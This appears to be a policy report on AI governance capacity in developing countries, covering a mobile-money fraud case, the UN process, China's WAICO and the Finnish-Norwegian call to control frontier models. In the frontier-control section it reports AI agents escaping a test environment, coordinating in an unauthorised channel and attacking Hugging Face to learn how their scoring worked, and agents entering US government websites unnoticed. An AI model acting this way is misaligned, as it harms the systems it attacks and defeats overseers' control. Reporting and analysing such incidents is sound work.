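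The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July, lists these members, as the institute also did in February. Kenya is the only developing country among them, since Singapore is high-income.

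More developing countries have or plan an AI safety institute than membership alone indicates. *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, from the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, covers existing and planned institutes in India, Brazil and China as well as Kenya. None of the four is a low-income country.

The average budget figure of $10 million has no source and may not mean much. The UK originally committed £50 million a year, or more than $60 million. If 11 institutes averaged $10 million, the UK's would account for over half of the total and the other ten would average less than $5 million. A $10 million institute would still cost about one and a half times as much as Kenya's entire data protection office.

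The claim about mandates is broadly right but too sweeping. Singapore's institute has published advice on testing whole AI systems in realistic conditions, including how to build representative data, and this advice is useful to anyone evaluating a hospital chatbot. But testing a system is different from monitoring it for years after a ministry has bought it. An institute that specialises in testing whether frontier models can assist with biological weapons is unlikely to notice a faulty welfare algorithm.

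Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. By comparison, a 2024 UK government study found 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK. The count of audits leaves out unpublished work, which may be substantial, since two of Eticas's own three audits were never published. Eticas also sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an association of algorithmic auditors, so both stand to benefit from the conclusion that more audits are needed. Most of the deployed systems are far simpler than frontier models, but the shortage of audits suggests that few people in these regions have had a chance to learn how to do them.

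### A mobile-money scam, step by step

Suppose a gang in East Africa uses a foreign company's chatbot to write messages in Luganda, a language of Uganda. The messages persuade people to send mobile money, which is held in an account linked to a phone number. The table shows what a regulator would need to investigate.

| Step | What the regulator needs | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the pattern | Complaints from many victims, collected in one place | Victims, police and mobile operators |
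| Trace the money | Transfer records and SIM card registrations | Mobile operators, perhaps in several countries |
| Identify the model | The gang's devices or accounts, and forensic staff | The gang, messaging platforms and police |
| Get usage records | Prompts, account details and payment details | The developer, or a company that resells its model |
| Test the safeguards | Luganda speakers, messages from the case and the same version of the model | The regulator can find the speakers; the developer controls the version |
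| Stop the scam | Frozen accounts and blocked numbers, then better safeguards | Mobile operators, then the developer |

The investigation could fail at the first step. INTERPOL calls East Africa a hub of mobile-money fraud and reports that criminals in Kenya obtained more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards in 2025 and drained about $3.8 million from mobile wallets, or around $31 per card. These were SIM swaps, in which a criminal takes over a victim's phone number, and they didn't necessarily involve AI. Few police forces would open an international investigation over $31, so someone has to link thousands of small complaints before the scam looks serious.

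Tracing the money is more promising, because mobile operators need a licence and have staff and assets in the country. But the registrations may use false identities, and the gang may move its money to a neighbouring state. INTERPOL found no unified regional framework for exchanging digital evidence.

AI starts to matter at the third step. An investigator cannot tell from a fluent message in Luganda which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. INTERPOL has linked AI to more than half of cybercrime in Africa, but that is much weaker evidence than an investigator would need to approach a particular company. Unless the police seize a phone or laptop, the regulator may never learn which developer to ask.

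If it does find out, it has to request the records from abroad. Mutual legal assistance, the formal way one state asks another for evidence, can be slow because the procedures are complicated and the points of contact unclear. The records may no longer exist by the time a request arrives. If the gang ran an open-weight model on its own computer, the developer never had records of what it did.

The regulator can have a few native speakers ask the public version of the chatbot, in Luganda, to write similar messages. But if the chatbot refuses, the regulator cannot tell whether the developer has since fixed the problem or the gang found a way around the safeguards. The developer could quickly find out by running the same requests on the older version.

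The regulator can limit the damage without the developer's help by having operators freeze accounts, block numbers and delay suspicious transfers, but it cannot stop the gang from using the same model on people in another country.

### Weak states and new problems

Much of this investigation would be just as hard if the gang had written every message by hand. Two comparisons help separate a state's general weakness from problems specific to AI.

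One comparison is with older technologies in the same countries. African police forces were short of forensic staff before chatbots became common, and late payments from Kenya's Treasury have nothing to do with AI. Albayaydh and Flechais cite research on 78 countries which found that regional differences in the culture and society part of national cybersecurity scores mostly reflected development and internet use. A better AI law would not fix these problems because they are not specific to AI.

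The United Nations Panel found that rich countries whose regulators work well also struggle to assess frontier models, so weak institutions cannot be the whole explanation. Every government has to deal with developers' control of test data, models that behave differently under testing and the speed of new releases. Poorer countries have less money and leverage to respond.

Staffing problems are partly general and partly specific to AI. Kenya's data protection office would have trouble keeping experts even if frontier AI did not exist, but AI has created a new group of specialists whom almost every government finds hard to hire. A small market makes it harder to regulate any foreign digital service. The shortage of tests in local languages is more specific to AI, because a model can be competent in English and unreliable in Luganda, whereas a payment system's calculations don't depend on the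 language.

Country rankings do little to explain why many governments lack the capacity to regulate AI. Albayaydh and Flechais report an analysis of seven AI-readiness indexes in which the average correlation between indexes was only 33–47%. A better test would be to follow one agency's investigations of two frauds of similar size, one with AI and one without, and record where each stalled.

### Political choice and funding

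Some governments may have weak AI regulators because they have other priorities. Chatham House says that many countries in the global South put access to AI infrastructure, data and computing power ahead of independent regulation because they depend on the United States or China for technology. In the Fudan University report, Cai and Guan class most African Union members as "development-first" partly because of this preference. They looked at draft laws and budget priorities as well as capacity.

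Brazil's AI budget suggests that oversight is a low priority. The country's AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, of which less than half of one per cent is for oversight and governance, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. That is at most about $21 million. Brazil could clearly have afforded more, although some oversight may be funded outside the plan.

This also happens in developed countries. Chatham House notes that France and Germany lobbied to weaken the EU's rules for the most general models, and that the UK government promised AI regulation but then focused on attracting American investment.

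Political choice is only part of the explanation. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (International Telecommunication Union, 2025) summarises discussions which concluded that many countries lack skills, institutions, infrastructure and finance even where the political will exists. Political choice and lack of capacity also affect each other. A finance minister who expects foreign companies to ignore the regulator has a good reason to spend the money on data centres instead, and the regulator then stays too weak to make those companies comply. A low budget alone does not show whether the political choice or the lack of capacity came first.

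A third explanation, from Galdon Clavell and Magaard, is that the gap in oversight is at root a funding problem, because auditors will appear once someone is willing to pay for audits. They want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants, which to their knowledge no major funder does. Their 13 assessments in Africa and Asia-Pacific lend this some support, since the work was cheap and found significant, fixable risks in every system.

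But the developers in those projects were willing to cooperate, and a funder had arranged the access. The same study describes state capacity as the "binding constraint", which is hard to reconcile with its claim that capacity is not the root problem. Funders could probably do a lot for systems they pay for, such as Rwanda's landslide warnings, but they would have little influence over a commercial chatbot that a gang in Kampala subscribes to.

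## The case for building capacity in every country, as the United Nations and China make it

Regulators that lack staff, money and access to developers could get some help with all three from abroad. The United Nations and China both say that richer and more capable countries should provide it, and both have been setting up institutions for this purpose since 2024. Both argue that AI affects every country, including those that build none of it, so every state should be able to help write the rules and apply them at home.

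### Why every state should have a part

Luganda-speaking victims of a mobile-money scam, for example, have no say in which languages an AI developer tests its safeguards in, yet Ugandan police, phone companies and Luganda speakers are most likely to notice the fraud. An international rule that obliged developers to investigate reports of such fraud would achieve little unless someone in Uganda could collect the evidence and send it. Uganda therefore needs to help write the rule, so that it covers this kind of fraud, and needs the staff to use it. Richer countries also have a selfish reason to help, because a gang that nobody can investigate in Uganda is free to defraud people elsewhere.

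Like the country's prime minister, the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, wants developing countries to help write the rules for AI. She told a UN Security Council session in September 2026 that they cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to a Reuters report published by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the session, said that 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN that year, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, compared AI to climate change, saying that developing countries should have an equal voice on both.

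The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) contains the most detailed list of requests. The South Centre, an intergovernmental policy organisation of developing countries, wants these countries to control how others use their national data for training, and to benefit from that use. It also asks for finance for AI infrastructure (including a proposed Global Fund), more partnerships among developing countries, mandatory sharing of knowledge and technology, open-source AI, and national rules that are compatible without being identical. Finally, it asks that developing countries have a substantive part in setting standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks.

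Only that last request is directly about governing frontier AI, although the South Centre also calls for institutions that can "test, evaluate and verify AI systems". Most of the other requests would help a country build or use AI. The South Centre treats them all as one programme because it sees AI as "first and foremost a development issue". But a donor could meet much of the list by paying for data centres, without making a health ministry any better able to test a chatbot.

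China puts more weight on sovereignty. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, argued that every country, whatever its size or wealth, has a right to develop AI and should share in decisions and benefits on an equal footing. This is a strong argument for giving every state a vote but a weaker one for having anyone pay for training, so the practical argument that rules fail where nobody can apply them matters a great deal.

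### The UN route

The UN route began with two non-binding General Assembly resolutions in 2024, an American-led one on AI and sustainable development in March and a Chinese-led one on capacity building in July. Wang counted 143 co-sponsors for the July resolution, about three-quarters of the UN's members. In September, governments agreed to the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the UN's broader Pact for the Future. The compact committed them to a scientific panel and a global discussion of AI governance. The General Assembly set the terms for both in a resolution of 26 August 2025, according to international law professor Magliveras (2026).

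The UN Scientific Panel collects evidence, and governments and others discuss it at the Global Dialogue. According to a UN launch statement carried by the South African news site IT-Online, the Panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates who answered an open call, and they serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments, companies and the UN. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

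The Panel released its preliminary report about a week before the Geneva meeting. Brookings highlights one of the findings, that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the Panel's evidence. Their caution probably makes the report easier for rival governments to accept, but a ministry without AI specialists has to work out its own response to the findings. The Panel also plans a short paper on how well different governance instruments work, which could be more useful to such a ministry than another survey of risks.

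Two ambassadors to the UN, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, co-chaired the Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. The plenary sessions covered AI's opportunities, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. The CADE Project reports more than 3,000 participants, including people from over 1,000 organisations outside government.

The co-chairs later published a summary of the discussions. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's office for digital technologies, lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

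- AI holds great promise, provided that countries build capacity and don't rely on access alone.
- Divides in infrastructure, data, skills and institutions still affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

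Almost any government could agree with these points. The second is the most useful for poorer countries, because it treats the ability to govern AI as equally important as the ability to build it. But a co-chairs' summary records what two diplomats took from a discussion, and it doesn't oblige any government to pay for anything. The Dialogue will hold its second session in New York in May 2027. Its current mandate ends with that session, according to Brookings, whereas the Panel has a three-year mandate.

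### Capacity first or safety first

In the consultations before Geneva, the organisers began gathering written submissions in January 2026 and received more than 1,500 from governments, companies, civil society groups, academics and technical experts. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most of the others ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high.

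Many of the people who put safety first in their submissions were probably writing from developing countries. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The submissions therefore don't fit well with a split between poor countries that want technology and rich ones that worry about risk. But they came only from those who chose to write in, so the result can't be treated as a poll, and the ranking does not show how close the second choice came to the first.

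A more likely explanation is that the groups have different jobs. Governments would receive the training and money, and would have to run any resulting regulator. Campaigners are more likely to ask what the government will do with its new abilities. For example, a police force that learns to evaluate facial recognition also learns something about how to use it. Campaigners have some reason to ask, because Aneja and Gupta say the Dialogue largely left out the use of AI in war and domestic surveillance.

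The two priorities overlap in practice. Teaching a health ministry to test a chatbot in Tigrinya builds capacity and makes patients safer. They compete when money is short, because a government may have to choose between spending a grant on computing power and spending it on evaluators. A donor who promised "capacity building" without saying which would meet the governments' first priority but might do nothing for everyone else's.

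### What a forum without powers can do

Critics of the UN route usually object that it produces only talk. Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, point out that the UN has no authority to turn the Dialogue's discussions into enforceable commitments, and that researchers and campaigners had already documented most of the harms under discussion. Magliveras goes further and argues that the UN's current initiatives cannot produce binding AI law and that nobody there is discussing a treaty.

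The UN's defenders reply that no other forum gives every government an equal seat. At earlier meetings on AI, many developing countries were guests or were not invited. Participants in a private Brookings discussion in July disagreed about how much an equal seat matters. Some saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. One suggested that the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions.

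The UN's lack of legal power matters less for building capacity than for regulating, because training officials and publishing tests do not require a treaty. They do require staff and a budget, and the Dialogue has no fund to distribute and no team to send to a ministry that asks for help. So far, the UN route appears to give poorer countries a chance to be heard and a free, independent source of evidence, but not much of the working ability that the South Centre asked for.

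Aneja and Gupta also raise a less familiar objection, that the UN assumes more AI is good for poor countries and treats limited access mainly as a deficit. That leaves little room to ask whether a particular system works, or who profits from it. They want the UN to keep the Dialogue but have it produce tools that regulators can use, such as disclosure requirements, purchasing standards and procedures for reporting incidents, and hold regular regional meetings closer to where people use the systems. For the health ministry, a template contract that requires a developer to report dangerous answers would be more useful than another declaration of principles.

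### American resistance

The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has kept its distance from the UN process. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a broad retreat. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the priority was to win the AI race and treated concern about safety as a hindrance. The administration's AI Action Plan contains little about diplomacy beyond countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The United States has also left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helped countries build skills in cybersecurity, a related field.

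The United States does not refuse all international cooperation on AI. Brookings reports that it took part in Geneva at working level, although Aneja and Gupta write of its "absence". Katie Strickland, a White House science and technology adviser, spoke there about AI adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. The US government also runs its own coalitions. By the end of June 2026, 24 signatories had joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and other AI inputs, and 34 other countries had signed a joint American statement on AI's opportunities.

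American officials have an understandable reason to prefer coalitions. Most of the companies that a global regulator would oversee are American, but the United States has only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly, so it would bear much of the burden of rules it couldn't control. In a coalition, it can choose its partners and set the agenda. The drawback for poorer countries is that this agenda is mostly about supply chains and selling American technology, and doesn't obviously include helping their ministries test that technology.

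Some kinds of capacity depend on American cooperation. The UN can publish evidence without American help, but it can't make a Californian company share its test data with a regulator in Dhaka. Participants in the Brookings discussion agreed that American involvement would improve any forum's chances of success. Aneja and Gupta accept this, but add that the Dialogue may be valuable partly because it makes room for countries that Western governments have long marginalized.

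### How China's plan grew into an organisation

China supports the UN's efforts and is also making its own. The main steps were a statement of principles in October 2023, the General Assembly resolution of July 2024, and a capacity-building plan that Wang announced that September. The plan covered infrastructure, industry, training, data and safety, and included ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. Only the safety part was directly about governance. In it, China offered to share its practices in testing, evaluating, certifying and regulating AI.

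China also set up a Group of Friends at the UN, with Zambia as co-chair, to promote cooperation on AI capacity building. Basu writes that the group now has 80 members, including UN bodies. Wang proposed the group in September 2024, two months after the General Assembly adopted the July resolution, so Basu cannot be right that the group put that resolution forward.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all 37 in *After the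 World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe.

WAICO's signatories include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia. No G7 country has signed, nor have India, Nigeria, Egypt, Bangladesh or DR Congo, which argued firmly for a greater say in the rules. Ten of the original 29 signatories, more than a third, were African, though some participants in the Brookings discussion dismissed WAICO as having few from Africa.

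These countries are not yet members in the full legal sense. Magliveras notes that the agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), published four days later, describes China as the first of 38 founding members to ratify. WAICO then needed two more ratifications before it could legally begin work.

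### What WAICO can do, and what China has promised

WAICO's stated purposes are to make AI available to everyone, expand cooperation, bridge the AI divide, and deal with AI's risks together. According to Magliveras, the agreement gives it six functions. WAICO is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, support capacity building, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. It is also to encourage joint research and open-source work, promote global governance in line with the UN process, and work with other international organisations. It covers only civilian AI.

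None of these functions involves testing models, inspecting developers or penalising anyone. But the power to coordinate standards could become important. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might eventually produce binding principles without a separate treaty, and that the UN would then find it hard to exclude WAICO from its discussions.

WAICO's Council of member states makes decisions, and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council tries to reach consensus, but if it fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The Council may also accept money from companies and individuals, as long as it doesn't distort WAICO's aims. An AI company could therefore help pay to train the officials who will regulate it, much as Kenya's data protection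 office has looked to industry to fill its own deficit.

So far, the promises of practical work have come from the Chinese government, not WAICO. At the Shanghai conference, President Xi Jinping pledged training for 5,000 people over five years, cooperation centres with six regional and other groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order* (Vaknin, 2026) describes the trainees as 5,000 experts. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) describes the pledge more modestly, as 5,000 places on training and seminar programmes. If those places were shared equally among about 150 developing countries, each country would get roughly seven a year.

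Seven places a year could make a real difference to a small ministry if the courses taught evaluation, but would do much less for governance if they taught officials how to use Chinese software. The weather system may save lives, but officials won't learn to regulate AI by using it. The Chinese offer closest to governance capacity came at a UN technology summit in Geneva in July, where the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their tests and evaluation resources.

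### Where WAICO fits among existing bodies

The case for a new organisation depends partly on what existing ones don't do. In June 2026, a month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other organisations, laws and declarations in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. The researchers, from Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, used public documents to code all 15 on who may join, how much formal structure they have and what they emphasise. One of the codes is a score from 0 to 2 for how much each emphasises closing the global divide in AI.

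| Emphasis on development | Western and like-minded bodies | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | EU AI Act, Council of Europe convention, G7 Hiroshima Process, OECD principles, Bletchley summit, network of AI safety institutes | None |
| 1 | Global Partnership on AI, Seoul summit | ASEAN guide |
| 2 | None | WAICO, China's 2023 initiative, BRICS statement, African Union strategy, UNESCO recommendation, UN Panel and Dialogue |

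None of the eight Western-led bodies puts development at the centre of its work, and six score zero. This is the best evidence for the complaint that the most powerful forums have neglected the divide. But the comparison is a little unfair, because the coding includes the EU AI Act, which is meant to regulate systems on the European market, and leaves out aid. Western governments pay for work like training officials in developing countries mostly through aid agencies, such as the German one that helped to assess farming and landslide-warning systems in Africa.

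Guey and colleagues also claim that WAICO would fill a position that no established global body holds, because it combines open membership with an emphasis on sovereignty and development. They measure the emphasis with a formula:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each term can be 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how much a document stresses it. WAICO scores +2 and the EU AI Act −2. Among the arrangements open to every country, only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative, which scores +1.5, are on the sovereignty-and-development side of the researchers' map.

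The formula is flawed, however, because it has three positive terms and only two negative ones, so a body that gave full weight to all five would score +1, not zero. The UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, which is also open to all, does score +1. Whether WAICO's position was empty depends on where one draws the line between UNESCO's score and China's. The researchers acknowledge that they did not formally test whether two coders would agree and that others might code the documents differently.

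They also made three predictions, and the signing in July allows an early check. They expected WAICO to attract mainly developing countries from outside the Western-led bodies, and it has. They expected no political test for membership. The agreement opens WAICO to all states, though the Council must approve each application and could turn one down. They expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group that defines itself by human rights and democratic values. The overlap is small, but Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the partnership and have signed the WAICO agreement.

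In June, WAICO scored 1 out of 5 for formal machinery, tying with two declarations for the lowest score in the set. The agreement has since added a charter, voting rules, a secretariat and terms of membership. On paper, these would raise the score to 4, but WAICO still lacks an agreed budget.

### Chinese influence and the risk of duplication

WAICO's critics think it will mainly extend Chinese influence. Basu expects China to use it to settle common positions among members, favouring state control over individual rights, and then take those positions to the UN. In CEIAS's collection of expert views, *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO could extend Chinese influence without any binding rule, because an organisation that trains officials, brings governments together and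 sets technical standards gradually shapes what those officials regard as good practice.

Dependence on Chinese technology could have a similar effect. Vaknin argues that switching becomes expensive once a country's firms and universities have built applications on Chinese models and trained staff to use them. Basu adds that a Chinese company's model might censor material about the right to protest wherever people use it. In *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, written for the Hudson Institute in Washington, Cronin warns that this "tech trap" could be more serious than the debts some countries took on for Chinese-built infrastructure.

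Chinese officials answer that they are widening other countries' choices. In *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Ambassador Jia Guide defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without having to take sides. Several governments already avoid taking sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Kenya, which belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, has also signed the agreement. Vaknin, however, advises Israel to stay out of WAICO, partly because joining could cause friction with the United States.

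Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions, but the July signatures have made that claim out of date. Basu's broader expectation still looks right: most of these countries will deal with several powers without fully adopting any one power's vision. The same training course can also both spread influence and build real skill. A fair test of WAICO would be whether an official who has taken its courses can evaluate a Chinese model, find it unsafe and advise the government not to buy it.

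The other common objection is that WAICO duplicates the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), drawing on the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. Chinese officials dispute this. Ma said that China supports the UN as the "main channel" and expects WAICO and the Global Dialogue to reinforce each other. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. His remark was friendly, but it presents WAICO as growing out of Chinese policy and doesn't address how WAICO and the UN would divide the work.

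The two overlap, since both promise capacity building and compatible rules, but WAICO is unlikely to replace the UN soon because its 38 signatories are only a fifth of the UN's members. Guey and colleagues think WAICO is best suited to helping developing countries agree on a position before they take it to larger forums. Veronika Blablová, another contributor to the CEIAS collection, expects it to bring together work that China already does with individual countries and to give China a standing group of supporters at the UN.

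Blablová also thinks WAICO could help by persuading Chinese developers to test their models more rigorously. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, and many developing countries are adopting them because they are cheap. More rigorous testing by the developers would benefit WAICO's members even before they could run such tests themselves.

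## The case for controlling frontier AI where it is built

Training officials in every country takes years, even if the UN and WAICO find the money for it. Some governments and researchers therefore want to start by regulating frontier AI in the few places where companies build it, so that developers fix or hold back a dangerous model before anyone abroad can use it.

### Why safeguards at the source could protect everyone

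Nearly nine in ten notable models come from the United States or China, so a small number of companies decide how most of the world's AI is trained, tested and released. Suppose ten companies' models account for most AI use. Checking each company's main model once would take ten evaluations, while 150 importing countries each checking all ten would take 1,500, many of them in ministries with no evaluators. The ten evaluations could also be better, because a government with legal power over a developer can demand test results that a ministry in Zambia could only request.

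Some safeguards are possible only where a model is built. Only the developer can filter the training data to exclude instructions for making a pathogen. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so the last chance to control it is when the developer decides whether to release it.

A model can also do harm before its release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was using in internal cybersecurity tests broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, summarised in Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), about 1,200 agents had joined an unauthorised message space and about 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. OpenAI had not switched on all the protections it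 uses in its released products. A law on AI services in Kenya or Peru could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was not offering these agents as a service.

Acting at the source is also faster than training evaluators. A duty on developers can apply to the next model as soon as the law takes effect. During a two-year course for evaluators, the software tasks AI agents can handle would grow between 11-fold and 64-fold at the doubling rate the UN Panel found.

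The argument is strongest for dangers that are similar everywhere, such as a model's ability to find flaws in widely used software, and weaker for harms that depend on local conditions. For example, a developer in California may remove a model's knowledge of pathogens but overlook its use in mobile-money scams written in Luganda.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made this case to other governments on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

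- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

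The second request matters most to poorer countries because it makes access to evaluation part of the plan for control, but it does not specify who would pay. The first request is oddly worded, since a company cannot make a test mandatory for itself. A government would have to pass a law, which the call does not explicitly propose. Testing before deployment would not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. Evaluators would have needed to inspect the test environment as well as the model.

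The call had 22 signatories at its launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). None of the countries is low-income, but five have been middle-income in recent World Bank classifications: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. By 25 September, Perspektif counted 26 countries, including France, which had joined two days earlier. If no country had withdrawn, five others had also joined, so between five and ten of the 26 were developing countries.

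Neither the United States nor China was on the list, nor were the United Kingdom, Italy and Poland. Their absence seriously weakens a plan that depends on the countries where companies build the models. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that the United States does not think global controls are necessary, while China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. At least three of the five developing countries that signed at the launch (Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa) have also signed China's WAICO agreement, so they evidently see no conflict between the two.

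The call has no legal force, but it has influenced later statements. The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) cites it among the efforts it builds on. The Paris text, dated 9 November, commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA said it lacks means of enforcement. Two weeks later, the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that, according to Finland's transport and communications ministry, the summit called for well-governed AI and a more even distribution of its benefits. The Finnish minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit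 had heeded the call, but she is not a neutral judge because her government was one of the two sponsors.

### Whether resilience in rich countries is enough

A common reply to demands for caution is that societies can adapt. If banks improve their security and hospitals prepare for outbreaks, the reply goes, companies can release powerful models and society will absorb most of the harm. The counter-argument on behalf of poorer countries has five premises:

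- Some harmful models will get past any regulation, so every society needs ways to avoid, withstand and repair the damage.
- These defences depend on institutions, such as working health systems, skilled engineers and officials who can reach AI developers quickly.
- Many developing countries lack these institutions and will not have them by 2030.
- They cannot copy or buy most of them from richer countries in time.
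- Models released in rich countries will also reach people in poorer ones.

If all five are true, resilience in rich countries does not justify an incautious release, because some of the harm will fall on people without that resilience.

Recent events strongly suggest that some harmful systems will get past safeguards. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, an opinion essay by Görgen (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents entered websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026, and that the company did not notice until Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions.

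Some defences may not need strong local institutions. A software maker can send a security update to a phone in Kinshasa as easily as to one in Berlin. Airports worldwide adopted similar security procedures after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and a reliable watermark for AI-generated images might spread just as widely. But a vaccination programme or a power company with enough engineers takes years to build. The premise is therefore most convincing for biological attacks and long power cuts, and least convincing where the defence is mostly software.

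INTERPOL's survey of African police forces showed a shortage of institutions, but the shortage varies a great deal between countries. India could probably build many of these defences by 2030, while the Democratic Republic of Congo would find it much harder. Rich countries may also be less resilient than the argument assumes. Norway's financial supervisor, Finanstilsynet (2026), cites a warning from the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body, that frontier models could strain the financial system's cyber resilience. This narrows the contrast between rich and poor countries, but it also makes incautious release harder to defend anywhere.

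Poorer countries can buy some protection, but doing so makes them dependent on the seller. Frontier models are becoming part of that protection. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as models that discover and mitigate software vulnerabilities. A bank in Dhaka might repair its systems sooner with one of them, so delaying a release could leave it exposed for longer. The resilience argument is weakest here because it includes the harm a release could do in poor countries but not the harm it could prevent.

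How far a model spreads depends on how its developer releases it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can refuse to serve customers in a particular country, although some people will get around the block. A developer has no such control over an open-weight model.

The conclusion mostly survives these tests, but it is modest. Suppose a cyberattack aided by a new model would close hospitals for one day in Oslo and for three weeks in a city with few engineers. A developer who considered only Oslo would underestimate the length of the closure in the second city by a factor of about 20. It would therefore be a mistake to decide whether to release the model based on Oslo alone, but releasing it could still be right, because the model might also be most useful in the city with few engineers.

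### Which developer duties reach other countries

A foreign law can help users in Ghana if it changes the model itself or makes useful information public, but it helps them much less if it changes only how a company sells the model in its home country.

The EU has some of the strictest rules in force. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and require a provider to withdraw it, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Developers outside the EU, including American and Chinese ones, must also comply with the Act if they supply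 the European market.

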